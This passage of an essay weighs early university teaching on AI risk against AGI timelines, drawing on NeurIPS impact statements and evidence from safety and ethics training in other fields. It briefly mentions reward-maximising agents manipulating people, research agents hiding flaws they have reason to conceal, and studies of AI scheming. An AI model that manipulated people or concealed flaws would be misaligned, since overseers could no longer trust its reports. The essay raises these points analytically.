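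Researchers seemed to favour the rule. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 59 per cent had agreed that institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of publishing before releasing work that might do harm. Because a leading conference is a powerful gatekeeper in machine learning, the rule reached thousands of authors within months, whereas chemical engineers waited decades for theirs.

The statements were uneven. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected those from all of the roughly 1,900 accepted papers and found that authors discussed benefits more readily than harms. Engagement also varied by subject. In a sample that Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read closely, some authors explained who might suffer and how, while others mentioned bias or privacy in terms general enough for almost any paper. Theoretical researchers often wrote that their work had no foreseeable consequences.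 Some of them probably could not foresee any, because their work was so far removed from its applications.

At its best, the exercise produced accurate predictions. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which won one of the conference's top awards, listed misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent academic essays among the likely misuses of language models. People have since used language models for all of them. The rule probably had little to do with this, however. OpenAI had already held back the full version of its previous model, GPT-2, for months in 2019 because of similar worries, so its researchers were considering misuse before NeurIPS required it.

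Researchers faced almost no penalty for a thoughtless statement. The organisers sent some papers to ethics advisers, but rejected only four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. In 2021 they replaced the separate statement with a question about negative effects on society, in a checklist that also covered matters such as reproducibility. Authors could usually answer "no" without risking rejection. The checklist has since become compulsory, and the conference rejects papers without review if they omit it. Its staff can easily check whether authors have completed the checklist, but not whether they thought about the answer.

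Some authors kept writing statements after the requirement ended. David Liu and colleagues studied 231 statements from 2021, focusing on whom the authors held responsible for preventing harm. Such analyses can show what authors were willing to write, but not whether anyone designed a system differently. Redesigning a system would have been difficult anyway, because authors write the statement when the experiments are finished and the deadline is close.

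Since 2020, Stanford University has required applicants for some of its AI research grants to describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. It releases the money only once a panel is satisfied. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that 58 per cent of the researchers they surveyed after the first year said the process had influenced their project's design. The programme had covered only 41 proposals, and researchers who depend on a funder may be generous when judging its procedures. The survey is still better evidence of changed conduct than the NeurIPS statements provide, because these researchers were asked about risks while they could still alter the design.

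## The argument for teaching risk early

Stanford's grant applicants had to think about risk while they could still change their designs. People who want universities to teach about AI risk now extend that reasoning from single projects to whole careers. Their argument has five premises:

1. Researchers' attitudes affect how safely they build AI.
2. Those attitudes form mainly during training.
3. Norms spread too slowly for anyone to create them once the danger is evident.
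4. Teachers already know enough to teach something that will still be useful later.
5. Teaching it costs little.

According to this argument, universities should begin teaching risk before the need is urgent. The argument rests on the unstated assumption that today's students will have time to use what they learn before AI systems become dangerous. That assumption was easy to accept ten years ago, but it is now the most doubtful part of the argument.

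A fair number of safety specialists share the goal of spreading a safety mindset. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 of them for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented an existential catastrophe, and to explain how. Eight mentioned technical solutions, seven regulation, and six the spread of a safety mindset and safety tools among AI developers. Interviewees could give several answers but were not asked to rate a list, so six is the minimum number who held that view. Everyone in the sample already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so their answers are a poor guide to the views of AI researchers in general.

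The interviews give less support to university teaching as the method. Only three of the six interviewees focused on culture. Two interviewees thought the way to win support for stricter standards was to show what models can do and how fast they are improving. Such demonstrations might persuade working engineers without a course.

### Why some work is worth more when done early

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the general case in a 2014 essay on when to work against existential risks. He starts with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. People see distant threats poorly, so someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may discover that it was the wrong one, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

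Other considerations favor starting early. A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens. A skill learned early gets more years of use, which is why people usually study at the start of a career. Early recruits can recruit others, and Ord thought an extra hour spent on recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. Finally, some projects have stages that must happen in order, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was least sure how much this mattered, because the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

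Teaching students to look for failures fits this account well. It gives them a skill and increases the number of people who have it. They can apply the skill to whichever danger turns out to matter, so nearsightedness does less damage. But Ord argued that self-improvement favours an early start only if the improvement lasts and needs little upkeep, and that recruiting too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. If graduates lose the habit within a few years, teaching them long before they need it is worse than teaching them just in time.

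Ord later added Owen Cotton-Barratt's point that if the danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it, so each extra contribution will count for more. Planners should therefore put more effort into early scenarios than their probability alone would justify. In education, this favours short courses for people about to start work over reforms to the first year of a degree.

### Researchers and the people they work for

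Researchers decide whether to rerun an odd result months before executives decide whether to release the model. Executives can only weigh dangers that somebody has noticed and reported. Regulation depends on researchers too. David Krueger has compared AI rules with speed limits, which drivers routinely break because few people think speeding is wrong.

Sceptics answer that a few executives make the decisions that matter. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, was then reviewing Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The review ended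 in late October and Amodei was asking his rivals to slow down too, so the estimate doesn't show that he was insincere. It does suggest that competition constrains even a chief executive, and a junior engineer has much less power over the pace.

Companies can also discourage research that might embarrass them before it starts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for unflattering implications. Researchers who expected trouble from this review avoided some projects. And a company can ignore an engineer who speaks up, as Bert Dunn's employer did before the Three Mile Island accident.

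Defenders of the premise can reply that many safety decisions are too small to reach an executive, and that some of today's students will become executives. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both completed doctorates before they led AI companies. But very few students become executives, and those who do take many years to get there. The premise is therefore true for flaws that a researcher can fix or report, but mostly false for how fast a company moves and what it releases. A course might prevent some accidents even if it doesn't slow the race between companies.

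### Students and converts

The way doctoral students learn from their supervisors supports the claim that attitudes form in training, as does some evidence from outside science. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin reported in 1989 that Americans' political attitudes were least stable between the ages of 18 and 25 and much more stable afterwards.

However, adults also change their minds in response to evidence, as Bengio and Hinton did late in their careers. Others, like Krueger, form their views too early for a course to have been the cause.

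Opinions are probably easier to change late in a career than habits. A senior researcher can read a persuasive paper and believe within a week that AI is dangerous, but will still have twenty years' practice at running experiments in which nobody looked for the danger. This is a reasonable argument for teaching risk early, but it holds only if students who learn to look for danger in class keep doing so in a laboratory where others don't.

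The word "mainly" makes the premise stronger than the argument requires. Students only have to learn the habit at least as well as older researchers do, because students are already in a classroom and have more of their careers ahead of them. This weaker claim still doesn't justify ignoring established researchers, who supervise the students and can undo what the course taught by their own example.

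### Waiting for the danger to become obvious

Safety practices took decades to become common in most other technical fields with a comparable history, and the replacement model gives similar figures for a field that isn't growing. But binding rules tended to follow within about four years of the accident or scandal that prompted them. If AI causes a serious but survivable accident, universities could start teaching risk then, with a far better idea of what to teach.

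That plan fails if the first serious accident is irreversible, and it may fail even if there are smaller ones first. Noah Siegel, one of the people McLean interviewed, expects developers to compare AI with early aircraft, whose crashes seemed acceptable because the invention was so useful. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) argues that we will probably remain uncertain about when AI will transform the world until it is happening, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. Ord also criticises officials who use this uncertainty to justify planning for whichever date suits them. He compares them with a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't.

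A more mundane reason to start early is that later courses can use the material. When the accreditor made teaching about chemical hazards compulsory, departments already had about twenty years of textbooks and teaching modules to draw on. Without these, someone would have had to write the material first and then train lecturers to use it. If a few universities teach about AI failures now, all the others could respond much more quickly later, even if the first universities' own graduates change nothing. But preparing a textbook and some exercises takes perhaps two or three years, so this reason alone doesn't justify starting decades ahead.

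### What will still be worth knowing

Some older material on AI risk remains relevant. Hutter's point from 2005, that a reward-maximising agent might manipulate people, still applies to systems that developers train by reward. A student who learned to look for that problem in a formula could also look for it in a modern language model.

Other material has become outdated. Daniel Filan, another of McLean's interviewees, recalled that not long ago many people expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Alex Turner told McLean that AI systems have not turned out to be literal-minded genies that misread every request. Someone who briefly describes a small program to a language model usually gets roughly what they had in mind. A course written in 2016 around game-playing agents and misunderstood requests would have needed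 a thorough revision by 2023.

A teacher can reduce this problem by setting exercises that don't depend on a particular design. For example, students could look for ways a system might earn a high score without doing its task. The same exercise works for a game-playing program and for an agent that writes software, so next year's lecturer only has to replace the system. Forecasts belong in such a course only as examples of disagreement. Ord warns that people who name a single year for the arrival of powerful AI risk discrediting their whole community when that year passes without incident, and a lecturer who names one could lose credibility in the same way.

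Students who do general exercises may learn to find flaws in classroom examples but fail to recognise when to look for them elsewhere. It is plausible that the skill of analysing failures carries over beyond the classroom, but much less certain that the habit of looking for them does.

### Teaching or advocacy

Any course on AI risk has to address the disagreement among experts about how large the risk is. Even McLean's small and sympathetic sample was divided. Seven of the 17 accepted, to some degree, the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control, and two explicitly argued against it. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1 per cent and worried more about extreme and permanent inequality, which she put at about 5 per cent. Teaching takeover as the settled view would misrepresent safety specialists as well as their critics.

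The suspicion of advocacy also has to do with money and social ties. Transformer reports that a tight circle of donors aligned with effective altruism funds much of the training for newcomers to AI safety. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with transformative AI, and is Transformer's main funder. Many safety researchers in the San Francisco area live with, date or used to work with one another. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared academics' traditional wariness of the field to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

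Close-knit communities can misread evidence even when their members are honest. Transformer describes a paper that compares recent studies of scheming by AI systems with research on ape language fifty years ago. The paper treats the risk as serious but warns that a small group of researchers who expect rogue behaviour may be too quick to find it. Some of the specialists McLean interviewed similarly listed insularity and the promotion of weird or extreme views among the movement's mistakes.

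Universities can teach AI risk without recruiting students to a side, just as an economics lecturer can explain the dispute over minimum wages. One test of a course's neutrality is whether a lecturer who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible could teach it and mark the exams. Students would earn marks for finding flaws in arguments, including the arguments that AI is dangerous. Leaving the subject out would not be neutral, because students would learn from its absence that catastrophic failure is somebody else's concern.

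A course acceptable to everyone may leave out the danger that made people want it. Hardly anyone objects to lessons on biased data or unreliable software, so a department under pressure could teach only those. Advocates have to decide whether they would accept such a course. It would provide most of what they need if their aim is to teach a general habit of looking for failures. But if they want students to take extinction seriously, the charge of advocacy is partly correct, and they would do better to defend that aim openly.

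### Full timetables and missing graduates

A three-credit course takes up 2.5 per cent of a typical 120-credit American degree. That is small compared with a catastrophe, but universities would have to drop another course to make room, and its lecturer will defend it. Chemical engineering departments resisted a separate course on process safety even after decades of fatal accidents. Adding half an hour of failure analysis to each of ten existing assignments would take only five hours of a student's time, but somebody would have to rewrite the assignments and mark the answers, and a rushed version could easily become another checklist.

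A less obvious drawback is that students who learn to worry about AI may decide not to work on it, leaving their places to people who worry less. Suppose that a course raises the share of students with a safety mindset from 20 to 40 per cent, that nobody avoided AI work before, and that people without the mindset fill every job the worried graduates turn down. If half of the graduates with the mindset stay away, the share among new researchers returns to 20 per cent, and if more do, it falls below that. Some would probably stay away, but half is a lot. That many are most likely to do so if the course teaches that working on AI is wrong, which is another reason to keep advocacy out of the course.

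So far, concern about AI seems to attract people to the field. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety, rose about twentyfold in three years. But these applicants want to specialise in safety. If everyone with a safety mindset joins a specialist team, fewer such people will be left on the teams that design and train the models. The argument for teaching risk early assumes that a safety mindset will spread among ordinary AI researchers. A course that mainly supplies specialists would be useful, but it would serve a different purpose.

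### Degrees measured against forecasts

Ord's 2014 advice assumed that roughly human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. He cited a survey in which 174 experts gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of such AI, while the median among a group of leading researchers was 2050. He recommended giving more weight to setting direction, building skills and growing the field over the next decade, and turning to research on specific risks in the decades after that. By that timetable, the period best suited to teaching ended in about 2024.

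Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, could arrive in two to three years. In December 2025 he had said it could still be five to ten years away (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*). He has also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention.

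In November, his co-founder Shane Legg raised his estimate of the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, according to Inc. Russia. Legg's milestone is more modest, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can. He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. A student who starts a four-year degree in autumn 2027 would graduate in 2031, after Hassabis's date and near the start of Legg's range for full AGI.

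Other forecasters expect it to take decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform even highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The survey set a far higher bar than minimal AGI, which partly explains the later dates. The panel also answered in the spring, before METR published its findings about Anthropic.

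Those findings are the best reason to take the shorter forecasts seriously. METR's central estimate is that progress has doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), Rodriguez reports an objection from Ord, who thinks an unusually large training run caused part of the jump in test scores and that the underlying speed-up is nearer 1.4 times. METR relied mostly on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted much of it, so outsiders can't fully check whether it answers Ord's objection.

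The estimate also covers only tasks that are easy to grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can reliably handle only much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. Even so, if a doubled pace lasted, a four-year degree would span eight years of progress at the earlier rate, and the examples in a first-year course would be badly out of date by graduation.

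The table shows how long different groups could work before a deadline 3, 10 or 25 years from now. It assumes courses start a year from now, a first degree takes four years and a doctorate takes five.

| Who takes the training | Years until they are trained and in work | Working years left if the deadline is in 3 years | In 10 years | In 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers already in work | 1 | 2 | 9 | 24 |
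| Students in the final year of a degree or doctorate | 2 | 1 | 8 | 23 |
| First-year undergraduates who go straight into work | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| New doctoral students | 6 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| First-year undergraduates who go on to a doctorate | 10 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Children now aged eight who later take a doctorate | 19 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The figures slightly undervalue doctoral students, who do real research before they graduate. But with three years left, a reformed first-year curriculum would come too late for all its students. Working researchers and students about to leave university are the only groups worth much effort, and a workshop at an AI company would probably do more than any degree.

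With ten years left, new doctoral students and many undergraduates would have time to do useful work but little time to gain authority. If it takes ten years in the field to become a gatekeeper, only people who already have jobs there could learn the habit now and go on to make hiring and funding decisions in time. With 25 years left, nearly everyone would have time to become a gatekeeper. An undergraduate who starts next year and takes a doctorate could do so with five years to spare. The argument for early teaching works as its proponents intended only with the 25-year timeline, which is roughly what Ord assumed in 2014.

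Nobody knows which horizon is right, but forecasts give a rough sense of the odds. The new doctoral students in the table would finish at the end of 2032. Ord reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, which gives a 63 per cent chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by January 2033. On that forecast, the students have a 37 per cent chance of finishing before AI reaches that level. Ord's own forecast gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years and an even chance by 2038, so the students would have between a 50 and an 80 per cent chance of finishing before it arrives. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

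A project can be worth doing even if there is a good chance it will come too late. Ord reasons that a book that needs five years to have an effect loses only about a fifth of its expected value, because there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first. He lists completing a PhD and training promising students among the slow projects that people worried about AI probably undervalue. By the same reasoning, a doctoral course might keep between a third and four fifths of its value, minus some loss for careers cut short. That may well be enough to justify a cheap course, but it would be a weak reason to spend the same money on a new degree programme before offering short courses to people who start work next summer.

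### If AI systems do much of the research

A degree could also lose its value before any of these deadlines if AI systems take over the work it prepares people for. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's AI was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision by August 2026, up from almost none earlier in the year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people still control the research and AI mostly assists them. METR expects autonomous contributions to play a larger role soon.

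Supervisors will need a safety mindset more than researchers did before, but will have less time to apply it to each result. Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Self-reports like this are often too high, but if this one is right, a researcher who used to check ten results a week for two hours each would now have 120 results and ten minutes for each. The most useful skill would be choosing which few results to distrust, which is close to what security professionals call monitoring for anomalies. Training a few hundred supervisors might then do more good than training many thousands of students, and most of those supervisors already work in the field.

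Developers might also train AI systems to have the same habit. A company could in principle change how every copy of its research agent looks for failures in a single update, whereas a university needs years to change one cohort. The premise that norms spread slowly would then largely no longer hold. But someone still has to decide what the agent should look for and check that it finds flaws rather than just writing plausible paragraphs about risk, as some NeurIPS authors did. An agent with a reason to hide a flaw can't be relied on to report it, so the people who check its work need to be able to find flaws without its help.

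Universities could still train people to examine AI companies from outside. In its August risk report, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the private data and judged that the public report had understated the acceleration. Regulators, auditors and journalists will need people who can do this kind of checking, many of whom will never train a model. If companies eventually let AI systems do research that no person reviews, the attitudes of human researchers will stop affecting the results. Outside inspectors will then have little to examine unless someone has required the companies to keep records that people can understand.

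## What safety and ethics training changes in other professions

Teaching AI students about risk early is only useful if it changes what they do years later. Nobody seems to have followed AI researchers long enough to find out whether it does. But vocational schools, factories, hospitals, universities and airlines have run courses on safety or ethics for decades, and some have checked whether the courses worked.

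### What counts as working

A course can change what people know, the attitudes they state, the behaviour that others observe, or the number of accidents and cases of misconduct. Each outcome in this list matters more than the one before it but is harder to change, because an improvement in one may not lead to an improvement in the next. For example, someone can pass a test on fire safety without caring about fires, or care about them and still prop open a fire door.

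The ladder adapts one by Donald Kirkpatrick, a specialist in workplace training, whose levels are reaction, learning, behaviour and results. *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* (van den Hoven, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) applies his version to courses for researchers. The ladder used here omits reaction, which is whether participants found a course engaging and relevant, because people can enjoy a course that changes nothing. It also separates knowledge from attitude, which Kirkpatrick groups under learning.

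Most studies stop on the lower rungs because a questionnaire on the last afternoon is cheap. Sample size is a problem too. Researchers usually express the effect of a course as $d$, the gap between the average scores of trained and untrained people divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

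people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect. That is about 150 per group for an effect of 0.33, but 1,600 for an effect of 0.1.

Training also tends to change behaviour less than it changes attitudes. Suppose that a course improves attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations, that attitudes and behaviour have a correlation of 0.3, and that the course affects behaviour only by changing attitudes. Behaviour then improves by 0.09 standard deviations, which most trials are far too small to detect. A study that finds better attitudes but no change in behaviour may therefore have missed a small real change.

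### Safety lessons before the first job

The study most relevant to the case for early teaching counted injuries. *Impact of initial OSH training among the under-30s*, from INRS, France's research institute for occupational safety, reports that French vocational schools have taught workplace safety since 1993 under a partnership between the education ministry and the national health insurer. Depending on the diploma, students learn to identify hazards, respond to accidents and remove hazards while designing a job, and this last skill is close to a safety mindset.

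Boini, Colin and Grzebyk (2017), who work at INRS, recruited apprentices and students shortly before they left vocational school and asked whether they had received safety lessons. They sent questionnaires every six months for two years, and searched insurance records for the 43 per cent who supplied an identity number. The 755 young people in the final sample held 1,290 jobs, including as shop assistants, builders and cooks, and had 158 injuries. After adjusting for the type of work, age, earlier injuries and other factors, the researchers found that people who reported safety lessons were injured at about half the rate of the others (0.51 times).

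The apparent halving of injuries among people who had safety lessons at school rests on a comparison with only 65 people, of whom 38 said they had received no lessons and 27 could not remember. The comparison group was this small because over 90 per cent of participants reported safety lessons, when the researchers had expected about 70 per cent. If the ratio of 0.51 also held before the adjustments, those 65 people had about 25 of the injuries, compared with about 14 if both groups had been injured at the same rate, so the whole result would depend on roughly 11 injuries.

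The statistical test was also lenient. Boini and colleagues tested only whether lessons reduce injuries, which gave an interval from 0 to 0.98 for the ratio. A conventional test also checks whether lessons increase injuries, for instance by making young workers overconfident. On the published figures, the conventional interval would run from about 0.23 to 1.11, so it would include 1, the value for no effect.

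The answers may also reflect a selection effect. Teenagers who can't remember whether their school taught safety may pay little attention to safety, and would then have more injuries whatever the school did. However, the researchers asked before the first job began, so a later injury could not distort anyone's memory of the lessons.

The comparison for first-aid training is more balanced, because 60 per cent of participants had taken it. In France this training includes the main principles of accident prevention. Participants who had taken it were injured at 0.68 times the rate of those who hadn't, with an upper limit of 0.98 on the same lenient test. When Boini and colleagues counted only self-reported injuries, the limit rose to 1.04. The French evidence therefore suggests that both kinds of teaching may reduce injuries, but it isn't conclusive for either.

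People who worked outside the trade they had studied did not have noticeably more injuries than those who worked in it. The researchers take this as a hint that broad safety teaching is useful across different jobs. If they are right, that is encouraging for AI courses, whose examples go out of date quickly. But the evidence is weak, because the study did not test whether the lessons worked equally well for people who changed trade.

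A Finnish trial has a stronger design but measured only self-reported attitudes. In 2015, researchers randomly assigned groups of students at eight vocational schools either to take a 12-hour course called *Attitude to Work* or to serve as a comparison. The 464 students answered questionnaires before and immediately after the course. Nykänen, Guerin and Vuori (2021) report in *Identifying the “Active Ingredients” of a School-Based, Workplace Safety and Health Training* that the course improved safety preparedness by 0.33 standard deviations. Students felt better able to ask for safety instructions, for example, and had more ideas about what to do if a colleague behaved dangerously. Attitudes to risk and the belief that workers can prevent accidents each improved by 0.22, and motivation by 0.17.

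These effects are small, and students answered soon after the course, knowing what their teachers hoped to hear. In a dissertation on the trial, Nykänen describes the gains as changes in the "antecedents of safety behaviors". An American school curriculum called Talking Safety also improved knowledge, attitudes and intentions, according to ISHN's *Curriculum improves adolescents workplace safety knowledge*, but students who intend to work safely may still not do so.

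To find out which parts of the course mattered, the Finnish researchers also asked the students who took it how much they had practised various skills, then compared the 22 groups. Groups that reported more practice in skills such as seeking safety information gained more in preparedness, motivation and the belief that they could prevent accidents. Active teaching methods, such as small-group work, were linked only to gains in motivation. These results don't prove cause and effect, since students who liked the course may have rated everything highly.

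None of the measured factors explained why attitudes to risk improved. Nykänen and colleagues suggest that talking to one another may have changed students' beliefs about what their classmates approved of, though the study did not measure those beliefs. The suggestion fits the evidence on pluralistic ignorance. If correct, it is a reason to let students discuss safety in class instead of sending them an online module.

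Caner (2026), in *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk*, reviews 32 studies, including the French and Finnish ones, and argues for active teaching tailored to each industry. The French study counted injuries but did not compare teaching methods, and the Finnish study of teaching methods did not count injuries, so these two do not fully support the claim in the title. Caner also reports that 67 per cent of accidents happen in a worker's first month, but attributes the figure to Bhutan in one place and South Korea in another. Even if correct, the figure would show only when accidents happen, not whether a course could prevent them.

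### Training people who already have jobs

Studies of working adults more often count injuries, and their results are less favourable to training. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 attempts to make work safer. Changes to equipment and surroundings prevented more injuries than other approaches, especially when they worked without anyone having to decide to use them, as a fixed machine guard does. Measures aimed at a whole group or organisation also worked better than attempts to change individuals. The review concluded that training matters but is "not effective in the absence of other efforts".

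That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Dyreborg and colleagues list safety training among the measures for which evidence is insufficient or limited, and they rated only about a third of all the studies they reviewed as high quality. Their search ended in July 2015. It is safer to say that research has not shown much benefit from training alone than to say it has shown there is none.

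*In Search of Concrete Outcomes* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed only education studies that measured injuries. Of the 35 it found, 17 reported a statistically significant reduction. If education never worked and the studies were unbiased, only about one in 35 would show a significant reduction by chance. But even the eight randomised trials, four of which found a reduction, had a moderate or high risk of bias.

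Missing control groups don't explain the good results. Fourteen of the studies compared injuries before and after training, with no control group. This design can make training look effective, because a company is most likely to start training after a bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. But only five of those 14 studies found a significant reduction, compared with 12 of the other 21. A reluctance to publish disappointing results might still explain the good results.

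The reviews by Dyreborg and Li disagree less than they appear to. Li and colleagues included programmes that combined education with other measures, and many of the successes were either these programmes or courses that relied on discussion or practice instead of lectures. In construction, where most of the courses relied almost entirely on lectures, only one study found a clear benefit. Results were much better in manufacturing, where combined programmes and active teaching were more common. Accidents may also be easier to prevent in manufacturing, since a factory changes less from week to week than a building site.

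An earlier review of 22 studies by Lynda Robson and colleagues, which Boini and colleagues cite, similarly found strong evidence that training changes workers' safety behaviour but not enough evidence that it improves their health. Young workers have received especially little attention. The *Systematic Review of Workplace Interventions to Support Young Workers’ Safety* found only three relevant studies of safety, each on a different kind of programme.

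For an AI company, the nearest equivalent of a machine guard is software that blocks a model's release until the model passes certain tests. The software doesn't depend on engineers' memory, but, as with a checklist, somebody with a safety mindset has to decide what to test. If the workplace evidence carries over, companies should spend on such software as well as on training, and shouldn't expect lectures to replace it.

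### More reports, same opinion

In one trial, doctors' behaviour seemed to change after safety training, but their stated view of safety did not. In *Effectiveness of an educational intervention to improve the safety culture*, González-Formoso, Clavería and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned pairs of final-year family medicine trainees and their tutors in Galicia, Spain, to a training group of 53 doctors or a control group of 46. The training group attended a two-hour workshop, recorded safety incidents in their own practice for 15 days, and received an analysis of their records by email.

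Four months after the first survey, the median safety grade doctors gave their workplaces was still "acceptable" in both groups. But the share of the training group who said they had reported three or more incidents in the past year rose from 2 to 31 per cent, while the number in the control group remained at one. The odds of reporting that many incidents were about 14 times higher in the training group, though the interval around this estimate ran from 2.4 to 354 because only one doctor in the control group had reported that many.

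The recording exercise could account for much of this increase, because the question about the past year also covered the 15 days when doctors were told to record incidents as part of the trial. If the teaching caused the increase, that would be an impressive result for two hours. A follow-up a year later, asking only about reports since the exercise, would have been far more informative. The number of reports is also an awkward measure, since it rises both when doctors become more open and when they make more mistakes.

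The workshop may have changed attitudes even if the safety grade stayed the same. A doctor who learns to notice incidents may rate the clinic's safety lower, which could hide any real improvement. AI courses could face the same problem if they measured success by asking graduates how safe their laboratory was. The answers would be harder to misread if the courses asked for an example of a flaw graduates had found since the course.

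### Research ethics courses

Universities have taught research ethics on a large scale. As in AI safety, the people they train work largely unsupervised and rarely see the harm they cause. Van den Hoven and colleagues report that few studies check whether researchers apply the lessons outside the classroom. To show whether the courses reduce misconduct, a study would have to follow researchers for years and separate the effect of teaching from other influences.

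Ethics teaching in the sciences has produced respectable results on basic measures of learning. Alison Antes and colleagues combined 26 evaluations of such teaching in 2009, and Logan Watts and colleagues combined a larger set in 2017. The average gains were roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Most of the tests measured things like knowledge of the rules or reasoning about invented cases, and a student can do well on these tests but forget the lessons once in the laboratory.

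Courses that use cases and give students practice tend to do better. As van den Hoven and colleagues summarise it, Watts and colleagues favoured fairly long, moderately complex cases and frequent practice throughout the course. They also found that cases worked better when they had little emotional content and were not very realistic. However, a later analysis by Johannes Katsarov and colleagues identified hands-on learning and emotional engagement with ethical decisions as the best predictor of success. Given this conflict, people designing courses on AI disasters can't be confident about how vivid to make the cases. A harrowing case may hold students' attention but also distract them from the reasoning they are supposed to practise.

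Some ethics teaching may backfire. In 2010, Antes and colleagues evaluated existing American courses and found little overall improvement in ethical decision-making, with some aspects getting worse. One explanation they offered was that the courses make students overconfident about handling ethical problems. They inferred this from poor scores and did not measure confidence directly, but safety courses could plausibly have the same effect. A student who has found ten planted flaws in classroom examples may believe the next system is sound because no flaw stands out.

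In *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices*, Bruton, Brown and colleagues (2019) tried an intervention much shorter than a course. Questionable research practices fall between good science and fraud, such as leaving out inconvenient measurements. They randomly assigned 201 working researchers to one of two writing tasks lasting three to five minutes. One group wrote about how they modelled integrity in their own work and how this fitted their ethical standards. The other group wrote about why fabrication, falsification and plagiarism are wrong.

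The researchers then rated 15 questionable practices on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had described their own integrity were, if anything, slightly more willing to engage in them, averaging 2.83 against 2.63, and scored higher on rationalising such behaviour, at 2.71 against 2.34. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the task did not help. Bruton and colleagues suspect that the task encouraged people to make excuses. That would make sense if describing their own high standards made it easier for people to forgive a lapse.

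Every group had a writing task, so the trial can't show whether both tasks helped a little or neither did. Five minutes of writing was also unlikely to change the habits of a career. The result is mainly a reason to be cautious about pledges and mission statements, because asking AI researchers to write about how much they care about safety could make them feel better without making them look for problems.

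The average ethics course also tells us little about what good teaching could do, because universities often require so little. In 2007 the US Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF) to make universities plan ethics training for the students and junior researchers it funds. An expert workshop the following year concluded that one-time training would not work and that online teaching alone was inadequate, but the NSF still left the details to universities.

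*America COMPETES at 5 years* (Phillips, Nestor and colleagues, 2017) examined how 91 leading research universities had implemented the training requirement by 2015. At 78 of them (86 per cent), trainees could meet it with training they took only once. At 75, online training alone was enough for at least some trainees. Nearly three quarters of the universities required less than eight hours. At five, undergraduates could meet the requirement by receiving a handout, with no check on whether they had read it.

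All but two of these universities also held training awards from the National Institutes of Health, which required at least eight hours of face-to-face teaching, so they were capable of more. The funders' different rules probably explain much of the difference in effort. Phillips and colleagues counted requirements and did not measure learning, so their study cannot be placed on the ladder. But it suggests that if an accreditor or funder required AI safety training without specifying its content, many departments would buy an online module.

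### What half a standard deviation is worth

Medicine has far more randomised trials on empathy, which people often regard as part of character. *A systematic review identifying effective teaching methods and their combinations* (Ngo, Sokolovic and colleagues, 2025) pooled 111 studies of empathy training for doctors and medical students, with 11,111 participants. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations (interval 0.40 to 0.60), so an average trained doctor would score higher than about 69 per cent of untrained ones.

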